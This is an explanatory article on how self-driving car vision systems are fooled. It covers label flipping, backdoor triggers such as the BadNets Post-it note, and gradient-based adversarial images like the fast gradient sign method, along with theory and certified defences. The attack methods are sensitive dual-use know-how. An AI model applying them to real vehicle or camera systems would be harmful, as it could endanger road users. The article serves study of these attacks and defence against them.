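# Mislabelled Training Images and Adversarial Images: How Vision Systems Are Fooled and What It Means for Self-Driving Cars

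## How vision systems learn from labelled images, and how they can be attacked

A vision system is software that identifies what camera images show. Self-driving cars use such systems to find vehicles, people, lane markings and road signs. Most are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose settings are learned from example images labelled with answers. An attacker can interfere while the network is learning or after it has finished.

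A self-driving car might read a stop sign as a speed limit sign because its training images included stop signs labelled "speed limit" and the network learned to reproduce that error. A network that was trained correctly and reads ordinary stop signs well can make the same mistake if someone puts a pattern on the sign that changes the network's output. Researchers have caused the mistake in both ways. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used corrupted training images and a yellow Post-it note, while other teams put stickers on signs and left the model unchanged.

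NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes the same distinction in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. *Data poisoning* changes the training data so that the trained model makes errors the attacker wants. *Evasion* misleads an already trained model, and the image or object used to do this is an *adversarial image*. People often confuse the two, which has practical consequences. Cleaning up a dataset, for instance, removes wrong labels but does not protect a soundly trained model from a sticker designed to fool it.

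### Learning from labels

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers, one brightness value per pixel, and a colour image has three values per pixel. A *classifier* takes this list and assigns the image one category. Gu and colleagues write the classifier as a function F with adjustable parameters Θ, most of which are *weights*. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer gives a probability for every category, and the model's answer is the most probable one.

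Before training, the weights are more or less random and so are the answers. Training uses a set of images x, each with a *label* z, the answer attached to it, such as "stop sign". A *loss* function L measures how far the model's output lies from the label. The goal is the set of weights with the smallest total loss over all the training images:

Θ* = arg min Σ L(F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ)

A common choice of loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled category. If the label is "stop sign", the loss is about 0.1 when the model gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 when the probability is 0.1. Nobody knows how to find the best weights efficiently for networks in general, so training improves them in small steps. For each batch of images, the program computes the *gradient*, which shows whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower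 the loss, and how steeply. It then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

No step in this procedure compares the label with the real world. If the label on that first image were changed to "speed limit", the model's 0.9 for "stop sign" would leave at most 0.1 for "speed limit", and the loss would rise to at least 2.3. The gradient would then move the weights towards the false answer exactly as it would towards a true one.

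An attacker who can't alter the training can also use the gradient. With the weights fixed, the same calculus shows how changing each *pixel* would affect the loss, and so which pixels to lighten or darken to make the correct answer less likely. Many methods for making adversarial images start from this calculation.

Engineers test a trained model on images they held out of training, because a model can do well on its training images by memorising them. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that the model gets right. It measures everyday performance reasonably well but security poorly. If no test image carries the attacker's sticker, the score doesn't show how the sticker affects the model. And if the test labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, repeating those mistakes raises the model's score.

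### Finding objects in a scene

A classifier gives one label to a whole image, but a street scene contains many objects. A self-driving car therefore needs a *detector*, a model that finds each object in a scene, draws a box around it and names it. The traffic sign detector that Gu and colleagues used is based on a design called Faster R-CNN, which has three networks. The first extracts visual features from the image, the second proposes boxes that might contain an object, and the third classifies each box as a type of sign or as "not a sign".

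The training images for a detector therefore carry boxes as well as names, and a poisoner could corrupt either. Deleting the box round a pedestrian, for example, would make training treat the pedestrian as background. Once the detector is trained, an attacker can use a *hiding attack* to make it miss a real object, or an *appearing attack* to make it report an object that isn't there.

According to NIST, detectors are harder to fool than classifiers because an adversarial pattern has to work in several candidate boxes of different sizes at once. A printed pattern must also work despite changes in distance, angle and light, and despite the limits of the camera. A high success rate against a classifier that receives neatly cropped signs is therefore weak evidence that the pattern would fool a detector in traffic.

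### From a camera frame to the brakes

Suppose a car approaches the stop sign at 50 km/h and its camera takes 30 frames a second. The car moves just under half a metre between frames, so the camera takes a little over a hundred pictures of the sign in the last 50 metres. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes the stages that such pictures typically pass through.

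The system first detects objects in each frame and draws a box around each one. Tracking then links an object's boxes across successive frames to estimate its position and, if it moves, its speed. A tracker that combines many frames can tolerate one misreading, so an attacker generally needs a pattern that fools the detector for much of the car's approach.

The car also combines camera data with data from other sensors, mainly radar and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser pulses. Some systems merge raw data or intermediate features, so a disturbance in the camera data can affect the combined data before the system checks for it. Others process each sensor's data separately and then combine the results, which makes cross-checking easier but may lose some of the benefit of analysing all the data together.

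Other sensors help with some camera errors more than others. Lidar can detect a lorry that a camera misses, but it is much less help in reading the number on a sign. According to *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, cameras read street signs and traffic-light colours, lidar measures three-dimensional shape and radar tracks speed. For signs, the more useful second source is probably the map. Waymo feeds a detailed stored map into its system as an extra input, which leaves more live processing for anything new, such as a temporary stop sign. A map that records a permanent stop sign could expose a false reading of it, but the system may have only the cameras to identify a temporary sign put up that morning.

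The planning software then predicts how other road users will move and chooses a trajectory, a series of positions and times, which the car converts into commands for throttle, steering and brakes. Waymo adds a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. This should catch many bad plans, whatever caused them. It may not catch a plan based on a misread stop sign, because driving straight through an empty junction is within physical limits, and the layer can detect the traffic violation only if some part of the system has registered the sign.

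Real cars depart from this scheme in different ways. Gupta and Passerone list 13 cameras, four lidar units and six radar units for Waymo's sixth-generation system, and 8 to 11 exterior cameras and no lidar for Tesla's. Companies have also begun to merge the stages. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end design, in which one trained system turns camera images into driving decisions. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that people exaggerate the difference between the two companies, since Waymo has also published a model that maps camera data directly to planned paths.

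Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design between these two. Its components exchange learned numerical representations, and engineers can train them together, but they also produce explicit lists of objects and road features that other software can check. A *vision-language model*, which takes in both images and text, adds slower judgements about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. An experiment on a stand-alone sign detector therefore tests one component, which some cars may not have in a recognisable form.

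### Driver assistance and driverless operation

Whether a person is watching the road matters as much as the software. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE, an engineering standards body. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting rule from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, adopts this scale. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it can control both at once. Both levels are *driver assistance*, and the human must stay fully engaged. A Level 3 system drives by itself in some circumstances, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no such human as long as it stays within its limits, such as a mapped part of a city, and a Level 5 car would have no limits. *Driverless operation* means that no human is responsible for watching the road.

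SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns an automation level to the feature in use at the time, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and Level 0 in a side street. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only briefly, and so do functions that only inform or warn the driver. Both kinds of system can still depend on a camera, and attackers can still target them.

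If a driver-assistance system misreads a stop sign, the driver can still react in time to prevent harm. In a driverless car, another part of the system has to correct the error. Driverless cars are no longer rare. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Tesla had more than 1,500 autonomous vehicles registered in Texas in November, up from 42 in May, and that Waymo added 771 vehicles there in six months. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab, one of the newest, has no steering wheel or pedals for a passenger to use and now carries the public in Austin and Dallas (Teslarati, *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas*, 2026).

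### Four kinds of attack

*Label flipping* is poisoning that changes the labels but not the images. A *backdoor* is a learned rule that makes a model behave normally until a chosen signal, the *trigger*, appears. The Post-it note was a trigger. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker alters training images, but every label looks correct to a human. Unlike these attacks, an adversarial image requires no access to the training.

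| Attack | What the attacker must touch | When | What a normal accuracy test would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels of training images | Training | A clear drop if many labels are wrong; perhaps nothing if the flips aim at a few chosen images |
| Backdoor | Training images and usually their labels, or the training process itself; later, the scene in front of the camera | Training, then again in use | Little or nothing, because the test images lack the trigger |
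| Clean-label poisoning | Training images, but not their labels | Training | Usually little if the attack has a few targets; a drop if it aims at general damage |
| Adversarial image | The image, or an object the camera will see | After training | Nothing, because the model has not changed |

The categories overlap somewhat. For example, an attacker can plant a backdoor with clean-label images, though NIST notes that this typically takes more poisoned samples than using false labels.

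The attacks differ more in the access they require than in technique. According to NIST, poisoning is difficult in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training. The documented cases involve systems that kept learning from whatever the public sent them, such as spam filters and malware scanners. An attacker may be able to fool a camera just by placing a printed patch in its view.

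Driving systems keep learning from the road, however. Waymo selects material from its fleet's driving, sorts it with automatic labelling software and retrains its models on it. In principle, an object that fooled the labelling software could put a wrong label into the training data without anyone breaking into the dataset. This would combine an adversarial image with a poisoning attack. Waymo tests retrained models in simulation before using them, which may or may not expose such an error.

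### What the attacker knows, and how studies count success

In a *white-box attack*, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its structure and weights. Few real attackers would have this knowledge, and researchers assume it mainly to study the worst case. In a *black-box attack*, the attacker lacks this knowledge. Some black-box methods send the model altered images and learn from its outputs, and NIST reports that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many queries is easy with an online image service but much harder with a moving car.

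An attacker can instead build a substitute model, design the attack on it and hope the attack also works on the target. An attack *transfers* if it works on a model other than the one it was designed on. Transfer may be the most important property of attacks on cars, because manufacturers don't publish the models they install.

The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended error, and it depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and as an error. For example, a model might misclassify 120 of 200 video frames of a stop sign with a sticker on it, and label 50 of those 120 "speed limit". The success rate is 60% if any error counts and 25% if only "speed limit" does. If the model would have misclassified 40 of the 120 without the sticker, excluding those frames lowers the 60% to 50% (80 of 160). None of these rates is the chance that a car runs the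 sign. Running the sign would be a *system-level success*, which means that the attack changes what the car displays or does, and not only one model's output on one frame.

Evidence on these attacks comes from mathematical theory, experiments on image files, printed signs, simulators, small test vehicles, production cars and the record of public roads. The results can disagree without any of them being wrong, because the conditions differ. In a laboratory study, the attacker may have full knowledge of an old, openly available model, while in a test on a production car the model is unknown and is backed by tracking and other safeguards. Simulators also differ. Waymo distinguishes replays of recorded traffic, in which the other vehicles do not react to the car, from simulations in which they do. The road record reflects the most realistic conditions but offers the least control. It is also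 incomplete. NHTSA's order, for instance, requires companies to report only certain crashes, so they do not have to report a misread sign under it if no crash follows.

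## Theory: why a few wrong labels or small pixel changes can alter a decision

A classifier in effect divides all possible images into regions, one for each category. Wrong labels in the training data move the boundaries between these regions, so an unaltered image can change category. To make an adversarial image, an attacker leaves the boundaries in place and alters the image so that it crosses one.

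### How wrong labels move a boundary

Suppose a simple classifier gives each sign a single score. Three stop signs in its training data score 8, 9 and 10, and three speed limit signs score 2, 3 and 4. The classifier puts the boundary halfway between the two class averages, 9 and 3. The boundary is therefore 6, and a new sign that scores 6.5 counts as a stop sign.

Now someone relabels the stop sign that scored 8 as a speed limit sign. The "stop" average rises to 9.5 because that class has lost its lowest score, and the "speed limit" average rises to 4.25 because that class has gained a high one. The boundary moves to 6.875, so the sign that scored 6.5 is now classified as a speed limit sign.

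| Labels changed | "Stop" average | "Speed limit" average | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| The 8 becomes "speed limit" | 9.5 | 4.25 | 6.875 |
| The 10 becomes "speed limit" | 8.5 | 4.75 | 6.625 |
| The 8 and the 9 become "speed limit" | 10 | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| The 8 becomes "speed limit" and the 4 becomes "stop" | 7.67 | 4.33 | 6 |

Two wrong labels can therefore move the boundary by 1.6 or not at all, depending on which labels they are. Even with the boundary at 7.6, all six original signs are still on the correct side. An accuracy test on signs like these would show no errors, and only signs that score between 6 and 7.6 would be misclassified.

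Random errors tend to cancel out. In a large dataset with the same two averages and equally many signs of each kind, flipping a random 20% of the labels in each class moves the averages towards each other, to 7.8 and 4.2, but the boundary stays at their midpoint, 6. Flipping the labels of a random 20% of the stop signs and none of the speed limit signs introduces half as many errors, yet moves the boundary to 6.5. An attacker can cause such one-sided errors, but so can an annotator who keeps misreading one type of sign.

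The cancellation depends on this averaging rule and on the symmetry of the data. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) calls a learning method noise-robust if random label errors leave its probability of misclassification unchanged. Support vector machines are an older type of classifier that relies on the training examples nearest the boundary. They are not noise-robust, even when every label is equally likely to flip. Large neural networks have a further weakness because they have enough parameters to memorise individual wrong labels.

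Deliberately chosen label errors are still more dangerous than random ones. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) treats choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem. One of its methods temporarily lets each label take values between the two classes, so that a gradient can be used to find the flips that would raise the test error most. Another searches for sets of flips that reinforce one another. Both assume an attacker who knows the learning system and all its training data, so they measure the worst case rather than what an outsider could easily do.

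### Why a backdoor can leave clean accuracy intact

A flipped label on an ordinary stop sign contradicts the correct labels on similar stop signs, and training has to find some compromise between them. A backdoor avoids the contradiction. Give the simple classifier a second input, t, which is 1 if the sign carries a yellow sticker and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker adds three stop signs with stickers, again scoring 8, 9 and 10, and labels them "speed limit". The classifier can now compute

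score − 10t

and keep its boundary at 6. The signs with stickers end up at −2, −1 and 0, well inside "speed limit". The other signs keep their old scores because t is 0. This rule fits every label in the training data, the false ones included.

Training tends to find such a rule because the sticker always appears with the label "speed limit" in the poisoned data, which makes it a reliable feature. Once the weight on the sticker is large enough, the poisoned images have almost no loss, so they have little further effect on the other weights. Ordinary test images don't contain the sticker, so the new weight doesn't affect them and clean accuracy can stay the same.

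Real networks have to detect the sticker with the same layers they use for everything else, so the separation is less clean. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers in image classifiers, found that clean accuracy fell further as the share of poisoned images rose. It also found that large models were more vulnerable, because they can learn a complex pattern from a handful of images. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) proved upper and lower bounds on how well a backdoored model performs on clean images and on images with the trigger. The bounds apply to any backdoor whose trigger is always the same.

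### How tiny pixel changes add up

The arithmetic of an adversarial image is simplest for a linear classifier, which multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results:

s(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b

A positive score means "stop sign" and a negative one "speed limit". If the attacker adds a small amount ηᵢ to each input, the score changes by Σ wᵢηᵢ. Suppose no ηᵢ may be larger than e in either direction. Each term is then largest when ηᵢ is e with the same sign as wᵢ, which makes the term e|wᵢ|. The largest possible shift is therefore

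e · Σ|wᵢ|

and an attacker who wants to lower the score simply reverses all the signs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If a linear classifier's average absolute weight is 0.01, its absolute weights add up to about 1,505. Pixel brightness usually has 256 levels, so the smallest possible change on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1/255. Changing every input by one level, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces the score by about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in many classifiers, this is enough to turn a 95% probability of "stop sign" into a probability of about 95% for "speed limit".

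Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each input goes up or down by one level at random, most of the changes cancel out. The typical shift is e times the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or about 0.015 if all the weights have the same size. The aimed change is then 388 times as strong (388 is the square root of 150,528). Chosen label errors do more harm than random ones for much the same reason.

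Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this argument and built an attack on it. A deep network is not linear as a whole, but close to any given image the gradient provides a linear approximation of it. In the notation used earlier for training, their *fast gradient sign method* is

x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓ L(F(x; Θ), z))

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only whether each component is positive or negative, so each pixel value changes by e in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear classifier with two categories, this is the best possible attack of its size. For a deep network, it is an approximation that takes one gradient calculation, and later attacks repeat it in many smaller steps.

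With e at a quarter of the brightness range, the shortcut made a deep network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of that size is visible, though people can still read the digits. On a large photograph, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's answer with an e of only 0.007.

### Why trained networks have this weakness

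#### Is linearity enough?

The arithmetic proves that a linear model can be fragile, but not that real networks fail for this reason. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they did, and pointed out that designers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Apart from the success of the attack itself, their best evidence came from a transfer test, in which they gave a simple linear-style classifier adversarial digits made to fool a deep network. When both erred, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the older idea that adversarial images sit in tiny, scattered pockets peculiar to each network.

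Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, found the argument unconvincing. The attacker's shift grows with the number of inputs, but so does the ordinary score, and their ratio can stay the same. The shift of 5.9 above is not alarming if ordinary scores are in the hundreds. Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of handwritten digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier at each size and found that the changes needed to fool it were equally visible at both sizes. They also constructed two classes of images, one with the right half black and the other with it white, for which a linear classifier has no adversarial images. To cross the boundary between the classes, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and a person would then be unsure of the class.

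In their own explanation, the training images occupy a thin surface within the space of all possible images. A decision boundary can separate the classes well on that surface but be tilted so that it lies very close to the surface. A small step off the surface then crosses the boundary. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) add in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that a thin surface in a high-dimensional space has many directions leading off it, and an attacker can try any of them.

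#### High-dimensional geometry

A bolder claim is that the number of dimensions alone makes adversarial images unavoidable. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on artificial data. They trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million test points. An attack restricted to the inner sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

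They also proved that for any model with accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With 99% accuracy the limit is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. The reason is that almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever way one draws the equator. Even a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches nearly that far, so most points are close to it. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) extended this kind of result to models that make no errors on unaltered data, on the condition that no class is packed too densely into a small part of the space.

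Photographs don't seem to meet that condition. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a small region. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated the volumes that real image classes occupy and found that they shrink at least exponentially as resolution rises. With these estimates, the inevitability theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial image fell below zero, so the theorem gives no information about such images. This doesn't prove that robust classifiers exist, since the classes must also lie far enough apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, presents the geometric theorems as a warning, not as proof that robust recognition of real images is impossible.

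Smaller pixel changes do still fool networks at higher resolutions, as the theorems would suggest. The same 2026 study trained 192 networks, many with defences, on three image collections at several resolutions. It measured the mean squared pixel change needed to fool the most robust network at each resolution in 90% of cases. From 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels, the required change fell by a factor of about 6 in one collection and more than 20 in another. Forcing a particular wrong answer took a larger change than causing any error, but the gap narrowed as resolution rose.

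Tanay and Griffin saw no such effect, perhaps because they used linear classifiers and enlarged small images, which adds pixels but no detail, whereas the newer study shrank detailed photographs. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is geometry and the data or the design of the networks.

#### Useful but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to the features that networks learn. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. Some features are useful but not robust, such as a faint texture associated with one class that an attacker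 can reverse without anyone noticing. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage networks from using these features.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers altered each image slightly so that a trained network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, nearly the whole dataset now looked mislabelled, with a picture of a dog labelled "cat", for example. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when each class was always changed to the same other class. Guessing would score 10%, and normal training scored 95.3%. The small changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

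This result has held up, but it doesn't account for every adversarial image. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment and got scores of 62.0% and 33.4%. They then made adversarial images that fooled one network but not others of the same design trained from different random starting points. Networks that learned from these images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. The paper calls such images "adversarial bugs" because they exploit blind spots specific to one network's weights. By its measure, bugs made up about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary network when each pixel could change by up to 3 levels out of 255, and 0.2% when it could change by up to 8.

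*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are as useful as natural ones. If they are, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just score well on the task that produced them.

The distinction matters for cars because an attack on them usually has to transfer from one network to another. Fragile features make that easier, since different networks trained on similar data probably learn similar ones. Bugs seem much less useful to an attacker. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured their adversarial images that did not transfer, about 86% were classified correctly again, while about 95% of ordinary adversarial images kept their false label. A moving camera also changes the position and colour of objects in its images, though in a far less controlled way.

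#### Crowded representations

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) offers a newer explanation based on *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all be at right angles to one another, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is normally small, but an attacker can push many features a little so that the effects add up in the feature that matters to the decision.

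They tested this in miniature networks that represented 100 features with only 20 units. More superposition generally made these networks more vulnerable, and *adversarial training*, which adds adversarial images with correct labels to the training data, reduced superposition. In a full-sized image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced superposition, and only with an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found in artificial settings that attacks transferred 5% of the time between models that arranged their features differently and 98% of the time between models that arranged them alike. It concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can be vulnerable without it. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the reduction in superposition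 to the previous account, arguing that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features and so leaves it fewer features to represent.

No explanation is generally accepted. The fragile-features account probably has the best direct evidence, because its main experiment isolates the supposed cause and shows that a network can learn from it. The linearity and geometry explanations deal more with how such small changes can be enough to alter a decision, and both could also be partly right.

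### What mathematical guarantees prove

Since the cause is uncertain, some researchers have looked for defences whose protection doesn't depend on it. *Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for it. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the probability of the most common answer. If p is above one half, no change to the image shorter than

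R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, known as the L2 norm. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.84, for example, R is about 0.5. The proof works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap heavily. A short change can shift only a limited share of the copies to another answer, whatever the underlying network does. In practice a program estimates p from samples, so the guarantee holds with a chosen high probability.

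*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly, with proof that no change up to a stated length would alter the result. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% for lengths below 0.5. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised this to 56%, though both figures are now historical. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which has smaller images. On CIFAR-10, the best earlier method in its comparison certifies 69.8% at a length of 0.5 and 29.2% at 3.0. These CIFAR-10 lengths are measured with the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute pixel changes, so the results aren't comparable with the ImageNet figures.

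An L2 length of 0.5 is a very small change: spread evenly over 150,528 inputs, it alters each by a third of one brightness level. The one-level attack above has a length of about 1.5, so it falls outside the guarantee. Turning a patch of 20 by 20 pixels from black to white has a length of about 35.

The calculation is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image and over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time for 50,000 images, which works out at nearly two minutes per image. The Laplace-bridged method is almost ten times faster, but still too slow to keep up with a car's camera, which may take 30 images a second.

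Poisoning requires a different guarantee, which voting can provide. Engineers use a fixed rule to split the training data into, for example, 100 separate parts, train one model on each part and let the models vote. Each label is in only one part, so a wrong label can corrupt only one model. Suppose 70 models vote "stop sign" and 30 vote "speed limit". If an attacker had flipped 19 labels, at most 19 votes would switch, and "stop sign" would still win by 51 to 49. The decision for this image is therefore guaranteed against up to 19 flipped labels, whichever ones the attacker chose. In general, the guarantee holds when the number of corrupted models is less than half the winner's lead.

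However, each model learns from only a hundredth of the data, which usually makes it less accurate. The method also protects against only a small number of wrong labels relative to a large dataset, since 1% of 50,000 labels is already 500. If automatic labelling software makes the same mistake throughout the data, wrong labels can end up in all 100 parts.

Smoothing and voting each guarantee that an answer will not change if the attack stays within a limit fixed in advance. Smoothing's limit is on the total pixel change, and voting's is on the number of corrupted training examples. Voting offers no guarantee against a sticker on a sign, because all 100 models receive the same altered image and may share the fragile feature that the sticker exploits. Smoothing covers a sticker only if the resulting pixel change is smaller than R, and a visible sticker usually causes a larger change. *Position*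 (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, and notes that smoothing's guarantees cover changes added to the pixel values. Neither guarantee applies if a vandal twists a stop sign half away from the road, because this changes thousands of pixels by large amounts and does not involve the training data.

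## Experiments with mislabelled training images in image classifiers

Early poisoning experiments mostly aimed to make a classifier worse in general. *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) traces them to Biggio and colleagues, who showed in 2012 that an attacker who controlled a fraction of the training data could badly damage a support vector machine. In 2015 Mei and Zhu framed the choice of poisoned examples as a two-level optimisation problem. The outer level searches for the most damaging examples, and the inner level finds the model that training on them would produce. Anyone who tests a model poisoned this way can see that its accuracy has dropped, so later researchers looked for errors that an accuracy test misses.

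### Random errors and chosen errors

Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared the two kinds of damage directly. They trained three older types of classifier, none of them a deep network, on 8,000 images from each of two collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small pictures of clothing. When a random 20% of the digit labels were wrong, accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell from 90.1% to 83.0% for logistic regression and from 84.0% to 79.1% for a linear support vector machine. A random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

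They then planted a backdoor in the same models. They added a 3-by-3-pixel white square to the corner of some training images and gave them all the same false label. With 5% of the digit images poisoned, the random forest assigned every test digit with the square to the attacker's class, and its accuracy on clean images did not fall. The attack success rate was between 96.7% and 100% across all models, collections and poisoning rates, so the model least affected by random errors was as easy to backdoor as the others.

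Deep networks can also tolerate many random labelling errors, and simple arithmetic explains much of this. If there are ten types of sign and 20% of the stop signs get a random wrong label, the other 80% are still labelled "stop sign", while each of the nine wrong labels appears on only about 2.2% of the stop signs. A network that learned these proportions exactly would still classify every stop sign correctly. In this idealised case, it would do so until about 90% of the labels were wrong, because the correct label would still be the most common. Real networks do worse, partly because they memorise some of the wrong labels.

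A majority of correct labels does not offset deliberately chosen errors when those errors are consistent. If every stop sign with a yellow square is labelled "speed limit", the network has no correctly labelled examples of stop signs with the square, even if they are only 1% of all the stop signs.

### BadNets

In 2017, Gu and colleagues experimented with mislabelled images of traffic signs. In their scenario, the attacker is a company that a customer pays to train a network. The customer tests the network on private images and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The company can add training images, change labels, adjust the training settings and even set the weights by hand, so it has far more power than a dishonest annotator.

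The first experiments used handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They covered all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one. In the worst case, the network failed to give the attacker's chosen label on 0.09% of the triggered images, and its error rate on ordinary digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained on correctly labelled images. Some of the attacks worked only after changes to the training settings.

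For the main experiment, the researchers used 8,612 images of US traffic signs, in which every sign had a box round it and a label. They sorted the signs into three groups: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed on the lower part of the sign. To poison an image, they copied it, pasted a trigger on to the sign and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". They used the box to work out how large to make the trigger, but they had no information about the sign's angle and so could not tilt the trigger to match.

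They trained one network for each trigger and compared it with an honest one. The figures are percentages.

| Test | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs without a trigger, average accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Speed limit signs without a trigger, accuracy | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Stop signs with the trigger that the network read as speed limits | not tested | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

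The attack worked, with all three networks classifying more than 90% of triggered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean images also stayed close to that of the honest network. However, the second row of the table shows that the network with the bomb trigger lost 12 points of accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs, a drop that the average largely hides. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might well have become suspicious.

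In a variant, the attacker simply wanted any sign with the yellow square to be misread, and the network classified 1.3% of these signs correctly. The square itself caused some of the errors. A network trained without the mislabelled images scored 90.0% on ordinary signs and 82.0% on signs with the square, perhaps because the square covers part of the sign.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. The squares in the training images had all been added by editing, so this result showed that the backdoor could also work with a real object. The test used only one photograph of one sign and did not involve a car.

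#### Reusing the network for Swedish signs

Developers often start from a network that someone else has trained and adapt it to their own task, which is called *transfer learning*. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive this. They took a US network with a backdoor that caused random errors, kept its early layers, which extract visual features, and retrained the later layers on clean images of Swedish signs in five categories.

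The Swedish network built from the backdoored US network scored 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A Swedish network built from the clean US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor therefore survived in a weak form. It made the network misclassify more of the signs with the trigger, but not as any particular other sign.

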